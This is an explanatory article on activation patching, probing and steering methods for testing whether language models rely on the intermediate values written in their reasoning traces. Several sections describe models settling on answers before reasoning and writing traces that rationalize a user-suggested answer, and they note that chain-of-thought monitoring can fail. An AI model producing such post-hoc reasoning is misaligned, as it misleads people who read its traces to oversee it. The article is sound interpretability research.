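# Patching the hidden states of chain-of-thought tokens to trace intermediate results

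## Reasoning traces, hidden states and what a patch can show

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. On problems with several steps, the trace usually contains intermediate values, such as a partial sum or the name of the person who links two facts. The answer may not depend on these written values, because the model could have computed it while processing the question. Researchers can test this with activation patching. They run the model on one problem, replace some of its internal activations with activations from a run on another problem, and check whether the later steps and the answer change.

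### How a model carries information forward

A language model works on tokens (words, parts of words, digits, symbols), each at a numbered position. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, use arithmetic puzzles small enough to follow token by token. One of them asks for A, where A=2+B and B=1+3. After the model has copied out the first equation, its trace runs:

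B=1+3, B=4, A=2+B, A=2+4, A=6

The 4 is an intermediate value and the last 6 is the answer.

At every position the model turns the token into a vector, and a stack of L layers then updates that vector step by step. The vector at position t after layer l is a hidden state, h(t, l) for short. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give the update in a form that comes to this:

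h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l)

The term a(t, l) comes from attention, the mechanism that brings in information from other positions. The model computes it from h(1, l−1) through h(t, l−1), the previous layer's states at positions 1 through t. The term m(t, l) comes from a small feed-forward network that works on position t alone. Neither term depends on later positions. Before the first layer, h(t, 0) encodes only the token and its place in the sequence. After the last layer, the model converts h(t, L) into probabilities for the token at position t+1.

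A result the model computes at one position can reach later positions by two routes. The model can write it down, and the written token becomes the input at the next position. Later positions can also get it from the hidden states through attention, without it appearing in the text. Writing is a much narrower channel because it passes on one token from a fixed vocabulary, while attention has access to a long vector at every layer.

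At layer 0, the hidden state of the digit in "B=4" would be the same vector whatever equation came before it. From layer 1 on, the state includes information from the question and the earlier trace. Although the text at that position contains only a 4, the state can encode that this 4 belongs to B, that it came from a sum, and perhaps even that A will be 6.

### Patching in symbols

Call the run that the researcher alters the base run, and the run that supplies the replacement the donor run. The researcher first runs the donor problem and stores its hidden states, which a tilde marks off from the base run's own. Then the model runs on the base problem, and at position t and layer l the researcher sets

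h(t, l) ← h̃(s, l)

where s is a position in the donor run. The model computes everything downstream of the new vector as usual. Most experiments use two problems of identical shape, so that s = t, but nothing in the method demands it. With s = t and l = 0 the operation is the same as changing the written token at that position.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the logic with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network adds the first two numbers, holds their sum at a particular location, and then adds the third. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives 6. If the hypothesis about the location is right, replacing the activation there with the one from a donor input, (4, 5, 6), should change the output to 4+5+3 = 12. This is the counterfactual answer, the result of the base problem with the donor's intermediate value in place of its own.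 It differs from both the base answer (6) and the donor's own answer (15), and random damage to the network would seldom produce it.

The same approach works on a reasoning trace. Kudo and colleagues pair the puzzle above with a donor in which A=1+B and B=2+4, so B is 6 and A is 7. If a patch moves only B's value into the base run, A should become 2+6 = 8. An output of 7 would mean that the patch transferred more than B's value, such as the donor's finished answer.

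The method goes back to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which took from statistics the idea of splitting an effect into a direct part and a part that runs through an intermediary. The paper treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediaries. Geiger and colleagues named the swap an interchange intervention and tied it to explicit hypotheses about the algorithm a network follows, and Meng and colleagues used a variant to find where GPT models recall facts. Zhang and Nanda compared the variants in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). They recommend using donor and base prompts that differ in matched tokens ("The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in") rather than blurring a prompt with random noise, because noise may push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. They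 favour measuring the logit difference, the model's raw score for one answer minus its raw score for the other. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, explains patching with the same two landmarks.

The terminology in this literature is confusing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, refer to source and destination prompts, while Zhang and Nanda refer to clean and corrupted prompts. Either the clean or the corrupted run can be the donor, depending on the experiment.

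### Why a patch at the last layer does nothing

The update rule implies that overwriting h(t, L) at a past position t, meaning one whose next token is already in the text, has no effect on later positions, whatever vector replaces it. Position t can affect later positions only through attention, and attention at layer l uses the states of layer l−1. The highest attention step, at layer L, therefore uses h(t, L−1). The state h(t, L) is used only to predict the token at t+1, which is already fixed, so patching it has zero effect even when the model relies completely on the trace.

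Patching the last-layer state at the position that is about to produce the answer always reproduces the donor's output, because the output depends on that state alone. This is no more informative about the reasoning than the zero result.

A patch at layer l of a past position can reach later positions only through the attention steps from l+1 to L. Whatever those positions took in at lower layers came from the base run's original states. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, point out that a late-layer patch at trace positions may therefore have no effect in their measurements because the model has already moved the information elsewhere. Claiming that a model ignores its trace requires patching the lower layers too. A last-layer patch at a past position cannot affect later tokens, so it can serve as a check on the code. If a later token changes, the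 program is patching something other than what its author intended.

### The equals sign and the digit

In "B=4", the model predicts the 4 from the last-layer state at the "=", so patching that state interferes with producing the value. At the next position, the 4 is the input and the model is already predicting the comma, so patching there interferes with the stored copy of the value.

What a patch can change also depends on whether the rest of the trace is fixed or generated by the model. Kudo and colleagues use forced decoding, in which they fix the surrounding text and let the model predict only a chosen target token. The alternative is free continuation, in which the model generates everything after the patch. *REACT* (2026), a method for steering traces, uses free continuation. It edits only one state, early in the trace, so the edit can affect the answer only through the model's ordinary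 generation.

With the donor in which B is 6, the possibilities are these:

| | Forced decoding | Free continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Patch at the "=" before the 4 | If the 4 is the target token, the prediction can turn into 6. If the target comes later, the text keeps its 4 and the patch can act only through attention to the "=". | The model may write 6. Later steps can then use the written 6 as they would any other token. |
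| Patch at the digit 4 | The text keeps its 4. Later predictions can still change, through attention to the patched state. | "B=4" stays in the text, but the model may go on to write "A=2+6, A=8", a trace that contradicts itself. |

Free continuation shows the full consequences of a patch but makes their cause unclear. Once the model has written a new 6, the answer may follow from the patched state, the new text, or both. Forced decoding removes that ambiguity but introduces another. Suppose the patch is at "B=4" and the target is the final answer. The fixed text still contains "A=2+4" just before the target. If the answer stays at 6, the model may have ignored the patched state, or it may have used the unpatched 4 in that later text.

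### Three routes from question to answer

Information from the question can reach the answer in three ways:

- **Direct route:** question → answer
- **Text route:** question → written trace → answer
- **State route:** question → what the trace positions' hidden states carry beyond the text → answer

On the direct route, the position that produces the answer attends to the question itself. Any route to the answer that does not pass through the trace is called a bypass in the literature. Kudo and colleagues compare an arrow from question to answer with an arrow from trace to answer, and do not consider how the trace was produced. Their second arrow covers both the text route and the state route.

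The state route is easy to overlook because the computation can change even when the text of the trace does not. If a researcher places the same trace, word for word, after a different question, the hidden states at the trace positions change from layer 1 on, because attention carries information from the new question into them.

An effect of the written text can also be mistaken for an effect of the hidden state. The hidden state at a written 6 partly encodes that the token is a 6. If a researcher patches it into the base run and the answer shifts, the shift may come entirely from the digit's identity, which the text would have supplied anyway. Kudo and colleagues concede that hidden states carry mixed information, including features of the input text, and that they cannot rule out noise from this source. A cleaner test uses a donor run with the same token at the patched position. For example,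 B could be 4 in both problems, with A=2+B in the base and A=3+B in the donor. If patching the donor's state at the 4 into the base run changes the answer from 6 to 7, that state carried information beyond the written 4.

Researchers can also study models without a text route. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) examine a model that replaces the written steps with a short series of vectors. Only the direct route and the route through the intermediate positions remain, and patching different positions can distinguish them.

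Information may reach a model's answer by several routes at once. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, give the example of a medical diagnosis. A model may need its trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but factor in the patient's age separately, in a single step at the end. The trace is then necessary for the diagnosis but plays no part in how age affects it. Whether a model uses its trace therefore has to be asked separately for each value.

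### Present, sufficient, necessary

The weakest claim about an intermediate value is that it is present. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a value, such as B's, from a hidden state. If the probe succeeds on new problems, the state contains the value in a readable form, but the model may not use it. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no causal role. Vig and colleagues add that it is hard to separate what the model has learned from what the probe learned in training.

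To test whether a hidden state is sufficient for a behaviour, a researcher inserts it into a run that lacks the behaviour and checks whether the behaviour appears. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, insert the state of one trace token at the last position of a prompt that asks for the answer without any steps, then let the model continue freely. A correct answer means that the state was sufficient in that setting, but the model may not have depended on it when writing the original trace, where the same information may have been available elsewhere.

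Testing whether the trace states are necessary requires a patch in the opposite direction. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues start from a run with a trace, overwrite the states at the trace positions with states from a run without one, and measure how far the probability of the reference answer falls. They then apply a control patch at an equal number of random positions outside the trace, because any overwriting can do some damage.

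Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and use logic gates to explain why. The arithmetic trace has a natural candidate for each gate. The number 4 occurs in "B=4" and again in "A=2+4". If either copy is enough for the model (an OR gate), overwriting one doesn't change the answer, so a necessity test will miss both copies, while a sufficiency test would find each. The final sum needs both the 2 and the 4 (an AND gate). In a run where both are wrong, restoring only one will not bring back the 6, so a sufficiency test that moves one state at a time misses both, while a necessity test finds them.

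A swap between two well-formed problems can give some evidence of each kind. If the answer changes from 6 to 8, the old value of B no longer affects the answer and the new value does. If it changes from 6 to 3, the researcher knows only that the patch disturbed something, and a random vector might have done the same.

Any such result is also limited to what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads with one about the country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them can locate the parts of the model that distinguish the two politicians, but it will miss the parts that prepare the model to name a country, since both prompts require that. Similarly, patching between two addition problems in the same format can follow B's value through the trace but cannot find the parts of the model that recognise the problem as addition.

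## Checking whether the answer exists before the trace is written

Before patching a trace, a researcher should check whether the model has already computed its answer when the trace begins. If it has, changing an intermediate value may not affect the answer, because the model computed it from the question alone. A patch that does change the answer is also harder to interpret, because the hidden states at trace positions may hold a copy of the early answer as well as the intermediate value, and the patch would change both.

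The simplest test compares a model's accuracy on the same questions with and without a trace, which requires no access to hidden states. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports this comparison for five small open models on four yes/no tasks: spotting anachronisms, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, judging whether a statement about sports is plausible, and deciding whether a conclusion follows from a few premises. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, writing a trace raised accuracy on the logic task from 65.4% to 89.6% but made almost no difference on the social task (89.8% without, 88.6% with).

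This comparison shows whether the model needs a trace to do well, but not whether it already has an answer when it starts writing the trace. Cox and colleagues examined the hidden states to find that out.

### Reading the answer at the last token of the prompt

Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the colon is the last position before the trace. Call it t0. At each layer l, Cox and colleagues averaged the hidden states at t0 over the training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, did the same for those it answered with no, and subtracted:

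w(l) = μ_yes(l) − μ_no(l)

They then scored each new question by how closely its hidden state lines up with this difference:

s(l) = cos( h(t0, l), w(l) )

A high score predicts a yes. They report the probe's quality as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The label is the answer the model eventually gave, right or wrong, and the order of the options A and B was random, so the probe could not succeed by picking up a preference for one letter. With 500 training and 500 test questions per task, the best layer of each model gave these values:

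| Model | Anachronisms | Social | Sports | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

The best layer appears to have been picked on the same test questions, which would slightly inflate the lower figures. The near-perfect figures leave little doubt that, on two of the four tasks, the final answer is readable before the model writes any reasoning.

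Cox and colleagues point out that the AUC tends to be low on tasks where the trace helps. This pattern holds between tasks, but not across models within the logic task. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its trace on that task and also had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing (62.4% without a trace, 62.2% with one) and had the lowest. A low AUC can therefore mean either that the model works out the answer in the trace or that it never gets a reliable answer. The second explanation seems more likely for Gemma 2 2B.

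It's also unclear exactly what the probe detects. When Cox and colleagues converted the direction w into words from the model's vocabulary, they found general concepts such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. They conclude that the probe detects a concept like implausibility, which determines the answer in that context, and that the model doesn't need to store anything like "my answer is A". The evidence for this is patchy, because the top words for Gemma 2 2B are mostly unrelated fragments, with an occasional relevant word such as "unlikely" for the sports task.

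### Pushing the model towards the opposite answer

To test whether the model uses what the probe finds, Cox and colleagues steered it, which means adding a fixed vector to its hidden states while it writes. At the layer with the best probe they set

h(t, l) ← h(t, l) + α·w(l)  for every position t after t0

A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no. On questions the model had answered correctly, they pushed it towards the wrong answer, increasing the strength in steps of 2 up to 20. As a control, they pushed other runs along a random vector orthogonal to w and of the same length.

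Steering along w flipped more than half of the answers in the stronger settings, and it flipped more than the control did for every model and task. A flip rate near 50% is weak evidence on a yes/no task, because a model disrupted so badly that it guesses will also flip about half of its answers, and the control did level off around there. The comparison with the control is also somewhat inexact because the control runs included questions the model had got wrong. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B give the best evidence, since random directions affected them much less while w still worked.

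The steered traces are more informative than the flip rates. Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check whether each trace contained false premises and whether its conclusion followed from them. In some traces, the model invented support for the new answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had originally called "telling on people" inappropriate, but after steering it equated this with whistleblowing, praised it and approved of it. In other traces, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Gemma 2 2B repeated that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they are the cheapest.

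Cox and colleagues use the invented support to argue that steering left the model's reasoning ability intact, since a broken model could hardly pick false premises that fit the conclusion. Their own counts limit this argument. In a random sample of 200 steered traces, GPT-5-mini found 47 with false premises that supported the answer and 40 with true premises that did not. In 108 the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them either, and this share grew with the steering strength. So more than half of the flips came with reasoning that looks simply damaged. (The remaining 5 counted as sound, which must be a labelling mistake, and a second pass gave the same label in 81.5% of cases.)

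In the limes example, the early answer appears to bypass the trace, but the steering continued through the tokens of the final answer, so it may instead have pushed the model directly into writing "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the phrase that introduces the answer. Until someone tries this, the flips show that the direction affects the answer, but not whether the state before the trace does.

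### Decisions to call a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ran a similar pair of experiments on reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before they respond. The models had to choose whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and a set of questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

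A linear probe applied just before the first token of the trace predicted the eventual decision with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The AUC dropped at a point about 5% of the way into the trace and was close to perfect again at the end. The early probe agreed with the probe at the end of the trace in over 80% of cases, which still leaves room for a fair number of decisions to change during the trace. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools, and a probe could get those right just by detecting that the list is empty.

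For steering, Esakkiraja and colleagues again took the difference between two averages at the last position before the trace. They added the vector both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text. They tried to suppress tool calls in 100 held-out examples where the model had made one, and to induce them in 100 where it had not. At the strongest setting, these shares of the decisions flipped:

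| | When2Call, suppress | When2Call, induce | BFCL, suppress | BFCL, induce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with a trace | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B without a trace | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B with a trace | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true/false task flipped 0% of decisions for every model and benchmark. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. It is also a much cleaner control than the random directions in the yes/no experiments.

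The Qwen3-4B rows suggest that part of the vector's effect passes through the reasoning. If the vector acted only on the final decision, the model should flip about as often without a trace as with one, but in three of the four columns it flipped roughly twice as often or more with a trace. This isn't conclusive, because a trace also gives the vector many more positions to act on.

Steering made most traces longer. When Esakkiraja and colleagues suppressed tool calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, traces where steering flipped the decision grew from 537 to 741 tokens on average, and traces where it didn't grew from 208 to 477. When they induced calls, the flipped traces grew from 420 to 735 tokens, while the others stayed about the same length (158 and 156). In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the examples that flipped had longer traces on average even before steering.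 The model's early leaning may have been weaker in those examples and so easier to overturn.

GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified how the traces had changed. They agreed on 58 of the cases in which Qwen3-4B flipped to a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of these, the trace relied on made-up facts, parameter values or user intentions, and in the other 5 it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it. When the request was to "play baby Shark" and only a volume control was available, the steered model's trace concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

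Suppression more often produced long deliberation. In one example, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the probe predicted a tool call with probability 0.9992. The unsteered model made the call after five sentences. The steered model wrote nearly three times as much, got stuck on whether the city name needed a state, and finally asked the user for more information. Here the written trace contains a reason for the changed decision, so the steering may well have worked through the text.

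### Working backwards from a suggested answer

An early answer can also come from the prompt, when the user suggests one. In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined such a case in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23423, which the model can't compute directly, by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and gotten 4. In its trace, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5.

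To find out where the 0.8 came from, the researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are recurring patterns with a recognisable meaning, and mapped how they influence one another. The map traced the 0.8 back to the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. They then tested the map by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. Suppressing the group that connects 4/5 with 0.8 made the model less likely to write the 8.

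The researchers also varied the number that the user suggested, and each time the trace ended at that number. In a comparison problem involving the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it got the right result regardless of the suggestion. This is convincing evidence that backward reasoning can happen, but the researchers chose the prompts by hand and knew what they were looking for, and their map doesn't explain why the model picked up the suggestion in the first place.

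In this case, the final 4 probably does depend on the written 0.8, and replacing 0.8 with 0.6 might well change the answer to 3. That result would correctly show that the model uses its intermediate value, but it would not reveal that the model had written 0.8 to fit an answer it already had.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied suggestions on a larger scale. They gave three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option, such as an expert's opinion, and recorded whether the model switched from its original answer to the hinted one. A probe on the hidden state just before the trace predicted this about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole trace. By the end of the trace, a probe could identify the hinted option from the hidden states of Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with over 86% accuracy. This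 worked even when the model had not followed the hint, so information can be present in the hidden states without deciding the answer.

In the middle of the trace, the same kind of probe identified the hinted option barely better than chance. Every later position can still attend to the prompt, so this result doesn't show that the model had lost the hint. A probe's accuracy also depends heavily on which positions it reads. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes on single trace tokens performed near chance at predicting the final answer, while probes that combined the states of many positions succeeded.

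### Swapping the question and the trace separately

Steering can't distinguish the routes because it changes both the trace and the answer. Patching only the state at t0, using a state from a question with the opposite answer, would at least show that a flip in the answer started there. It would not show how the effect reached the answer, because the patched state would also influence the new trace the model writes.

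A crossed design separates the question from the written trace. The researcher takes two problems and combines each question with each trace, cutting the trace off just before the final answer. With the two puzzles from Kudo and colleagues, the base question (A=2+B, B=1+3) has the answer 6 and the donor question (A=1+B, B=2+4) has the answer 7. The predictions are:

| Question | Trace | Answer from the question alone | Answer from the trace alone | B from the trace, sum for A from the question |
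|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Base | Donor | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Donor | Base | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Donor | Donor | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Only the two mixed rows distinguish the hypotheses, and on yes/no tasks a researcher needs both. Suppose a model tends to say yes whatever it reads. It would seem to rely on the question when given a "yes" question with a "no" trace, and on the trace when given a "no" question with a "yes" trace. The researcher can detect this bias by comparing the two results, but would be misled by either one alone.

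*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) uses an early form of this approach, intervening separately on the instruction and on the trace. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) treats the long thinking phase of reasoning models as an additional variable, separate from the explanation they give afterwards.

Cox and colleagues supply data for the half in which the question stays and the trace changes. They took 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task and replaced the trace either with an ellipsis or with a wrong trace. GPT-5 produced the wrong traces by making small edits, so that they implied the opposite answer without stating it. The percentages of answers that changed, across the five models, were:

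| Task | Trace replaced by an ellipsis | Trace replaced by a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the anachronisms task, the answer can be read almost perfectly before the trace is written, and the models rarely need the trace to give it. Yet substituting a wrong trace changed the answer more often on this task than on any other. The paper's main text describes the models as highly robust to changes in the trace, which is fair when the trace is removed but hard to reconcile with these figures for substitution. The early answer is more like a default that the model drops when the trace supports a different answer.

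The logic task's answers, by contrast, are the hardest to read at t0, yet removing the trace changed at most a fifth of them. The model may compute these answers only when it has to produce them, by attending back to the question from the answer position. If so, the probe was applied before the answer had been computed, and a low AUC at t0 doesn't prove that the model needs its trace.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) also keeps the query fixed and changes the reasoning, using DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models. It inserts a hint into the trace and measures how often responses still include the expected element. It takes 100 samples per query in each condition, which helps separate the hint's effect from ordinary variation between samples.

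*Thought Branches* (2025) keeps the trace and changes the question. It starts from questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion, and picks 40 on which the hint made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that option. For each question, it takes a trace that ends in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, places the first sentences of that trace after the same question without the hint, and lets the model finish 100 times. If the hinted answer remains common, the written sentences carry the hint's influence, but if it becomes as rare as it was without a hint, the influence came from the prompt. Adding one sentence at a time also shows where in the trace the influence builds up.

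Hints have a practical advantage over pairs of different problems because a trace written under a hint still fits the question once the hint is removed. A trace from one puzzle makes little sense after the question from another, and the model may detect and correct the contradiction.

If the answer follows the new question in the crossed design, the question may have affected it directly or through the hidden states at the trace positions, which change with the question even when the words don't. The crossed design alone can't distinguish these two routes, so the researcher has to patch the trace states as well. A mediation index can then express the result as a single number.

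### Where early answers appear

Early answers appear most clearly in recall questions and yes/no judgements. Boppana and colleagues used two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, to compare two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps. At successive points in the trace, they predicted the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by cutting the trace off and forcing the model to answer, and by asking another model to judge from the text whether the trace had reached an answer.

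On MMLU-Redux the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond all three methods began near chance and improved at a similar pace. Boppana and colleagues measure the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader of the text improve. For DeepSeek-R1 this was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so about half the mismatch remained on hard questions.

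The result also depends on model size. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 was accurate early in the trace. The probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs started near chance, and its accuracy rose steeply only in the second half. One model may have to work out an answer that another can recall from memory, so researchers can't assume that the result of this check for one model holds for another.

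Training a model to reason at length doesn't remove early answers either. In GPT-OSS 20B, Cox and colleagues found much lower AUCs than in their other models on every task except anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly any more answers than the control did. But Esakkiraja and colleagues could read decisions to call a tool from the same model before its trace began. Whether an answer can be read early seems to depend at least as much on the kind of decision as on the kind of model.

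Early answers are much harder to find on tasks that require a chain of calculations. Kudo and colleagues could read little of the answer to their arithmetic puzzles before the trace. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that models resisted hints more on algebra problems than on commonsense questions, which fits the idea that an early guess is less likely to decide the outcome when the model has to calculate. In a counting task, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found that the model was reading the count from its trace by the time it gave its answer. Removing the contribution of the trace positions at that stage cut accuracy from 95% to 59%, while removing that of the counted items in the prompt left accuracy at 95%.

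The contrast with calculation also shows why an early leaning toward an answer is less than a finished computation. A probe predicting a yes or no only has to tell two answers apart, and a vague impression that a sentence is odd may be enough for that, so its success doesn't show that the model has worked out any of the steps that would justify the answer. The leaning can also change. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so in those cases the writing seems to accompany a real change in the model's answer.

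It therefore makes sense to sort individual problems, rather than whole tasks, before patching. A researcher can force an answer at t0 several times for each problem and set aside those the model reliably gets right, including any the probe missed. The model needs something from the trace to solve the remaining problems, and patches there are more likely to show what it is.

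## Replacing the values written in the trace

The easiest way to test whether a model uses an intermediate value is to change the value in the text, a procedure called text replacement. The researcher lets the model write its trace, replaces one number, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue from there. In the puzzle with A=2+B and B=1+3, the researcher could change "B=4" to "B=6". If the model goes on to write "A=2+6, A=8", it has used the number in the text. If it still answers 6, it got B from somewhere else. Text replacement needs no donor run and no access to hidden states, so it also works on models available only through an online interface.

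The deletion matters because the original trace repeats the 4 in "A=2+4", and the model could take the old value from there. The model could still get the old value from the question, which contains 1+3, or from the unchanged hidden state at the "=" before the replaced digit, which probably still encodes the 4 the model was about to write.

Replacing text amounts to patching at layer 0, so it is the natural baseline for patches at higher layers of the same position. If replacing a digit and patching its hidden state both produce the counterfactual answer on 70% of problems, the patch may have transferred only the digit.

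The replacement needs baselines too. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) suggests comparing a direct answer with the answers the model gives after four kinds of trace: its own, a correct one that the researcher supplies, one with a minimal error, and an irrelevant one of the same length. The irrelevant trace shows whether extra tokens affect the answer regardless of their content. The supplied correct trace shows whether the model can work with text it didn't write. If it can't, its answers after the trace with an error are not very informative.

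### Multiplication and grid paths

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, replaced text in the trace to argue that its tokens work like variables in a program. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on two tasks. For each problem size they generated 100,000 problems (fewer for the smallest sizes), trained on 90% of them and tested on the rest.

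The first task was long multiplication. The trace multiplies the first number by each digit of the second, writing out every digit and carry, and then adds up the partial products. The second task was to find the largest sum that a path can collect in a grid of numbers, going from the top left to the bottom right and moving only right or down. If W(i, j) is the number in row i and column j, the largest sum on the way to that cell is

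S(i, j) = max( S(i−1, j), S(i, j−1) ) + W(i, j)

and the trace is simply the table of these sums. One of their grids has 15 and 5 at the start of its first row and 41 and 61 at the start of its second. The trace has 15 and 20 in the first row, and 56 and 117 in the second, where 117 is 56+61.

When Zhu and colleagues trained the model to answer without a trace, its accuracy began to drop at three-digit by three-digit (3×3) multiplication, and it failed completely on larger numbers. With a trace, its accuracy was nearly perfect. On the grids, direct answers became less accurate as the number of intermediate sums grew, while answers after a trace stayed accurate.

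Zhu and colleagues conclude that the trace is necessary for such problems, but whether multiplication requires one depends partly on how the numbers are written. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small transformer trained to do 4×4 multiplication without a trace reached 89% accuracy when spaces separated the digits and 1% when they didn't. Patching showed that the model used a carry that it held in its intermediate layers and never wrote out as a token.

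### Which parts of the trace the model needs

Zhu and colleagues next removed everything from the multiplication traces except numbers and symbols. For example, "7*2=14, digit 4, carry 1" became "7*2 4 1". Models trained on the short traces did about as well as those trained on the full ones, and sometimes better. They infer that a trace mainly serves to store intermediate results. However, the models trained on short traces had learned from the start to work without the words. A model trained on full traces might still store useful information in its hidden state at the word "carry", and training a separate model on short traces wouldn't reveal that.

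They then encoded each number as a single vector. On the grid task, each vector had 50 entries, ten for each of five digits. If places are numbered from the right, starting at 0, entry 10k+x is 1 when the digit in place k is x, and 0 otherwise. The number 117, padded to 00117, has ones at entries 7, 11, 21, 30 and 40. One added layer turns the vector into an input for the model, and another predicts the next vector from the last hidden state.

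Packing the values into vectors made almost no difference to accuracy on multiplication, and accuracy was slightly higher on 5×5 problems. But the vectors replaced only the digits and carries, so the model could still read the partial products, the most useful intermediate values, as ordinary text. Accuracy fell more on the grids, where the vectors had to hold larger numbers, with a drop of 9 percentage points on 4×5 problems.

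To find the limit on how much the model can compute between one stored value and the next, Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring vectors on 5×5 grids. The model then had to do up to three rounds of comparing and adding between vectors instead of one. Accuracy changed little for values of one or two digits but dropped to nearly zero for larger values.

At the position just before a vector, the linear probes in this experiment could not decode the vector's complete value at all from the early layers, and their accuracy rose steeply around layer 20. This suggests that patching a finished value into that position in the early layers would do little to change which value the model writes.

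### Replacing a carry

For the causal test, Zhu and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen number in each full trace of a 4×4 problem. The new number had as many digits as the old one and, if it had more than one digit, the same first digit. They cut the trace off after the replacement and let the model finish. They counted a replacement as successful if the output matched a simulation of the procedure with the new number.

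In one example, they changed the first carry in 8493×7 from 2 to 4:

| Step | Original trace | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 3×7 = 21 | digit 1, carry 2 | digit 1, carry 4 |
| 9×7 = 63 | digit 5, carry 6 | digit 7, carry 6 |
| 4×7 = 28 | digit 4, carry 3 | digit 4, carry 3 |
| 8×7 = 56 | digit 9, carry 5 | digit 9, carry 5 |
| Partial product | 59451 | 59471 |

The second digit should now be the last digit of 63+4, which is 7, and every later digit should stay the same. The model wrote 59471 as expected. It could easily have found the correct carry from the 21 in the same line as the altered 4, but it evidently took the carry from the place where the format puts it. This is the simplest rule it could have learned. The product alone isn't a reliable guide to the carry, because in every line after the first the carry also depends on the previous carry.

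The replacement failed in another example, where the model computed 7967×1000. The trace again works digit by digit, multiplying each digit of 7967 by 1, and every carry is 0. Zhu and colleagues changed one carry to 9. The next digit changed correctly, so the model had used the 9. If the altered carry was the first one, the digits would now spell 8057, and the partial product should be 8057000. But the model wrote 7967000, apparently copying the 7967 instead of collecting the digits it had just computed.

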